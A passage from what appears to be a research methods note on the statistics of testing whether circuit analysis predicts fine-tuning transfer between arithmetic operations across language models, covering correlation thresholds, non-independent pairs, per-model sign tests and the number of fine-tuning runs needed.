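Four events in one model prove very little. Training on each of four operations and testing the other three gives 12 ordered pairs, such as addition to subtraction and subtraction to addition. The team could calculate the correlation between predicted and actual transfer over these pairs. With n independent points, a correlation is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds

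t / √(n − 2 + t²)

where t is the critical value of the t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For 12 points, t is 2.23 and the threshold is 0.58.

However, the 12 pairs are not independent, because each training operation produces three of them. If training on division happens to go badly, all three of its results may suffer. In the worst case, the 12 pairs contain only as much information as four independent points, and the threshold rises to 0.95. Testing more digit lengths and formats would add pairs without solving this problem, because the new pairs would come from the same fine-tuned models.

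A safer method is to treat each base model as one observation. For each model, the team calculates the Brier score over all skills and checks whether adding the circuit lowered it. If circuits were useless, each model's result would be like a coin toss. With five models, five successes out of five would not be significant, because five tosses all come out the same 6% of the time. Six out of six would be enough (3%), as would nine out of ten (2%). Models from one family share much of their pretraining data, so ten models from three families would provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones.

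Ten models, four training operations and three seeds make 120 fine-tuning runs, far fewer than the roughly 3,900 behind the main *TuneAhead* results. For a model the size of Pythia, each run could be as short as 500 steps.
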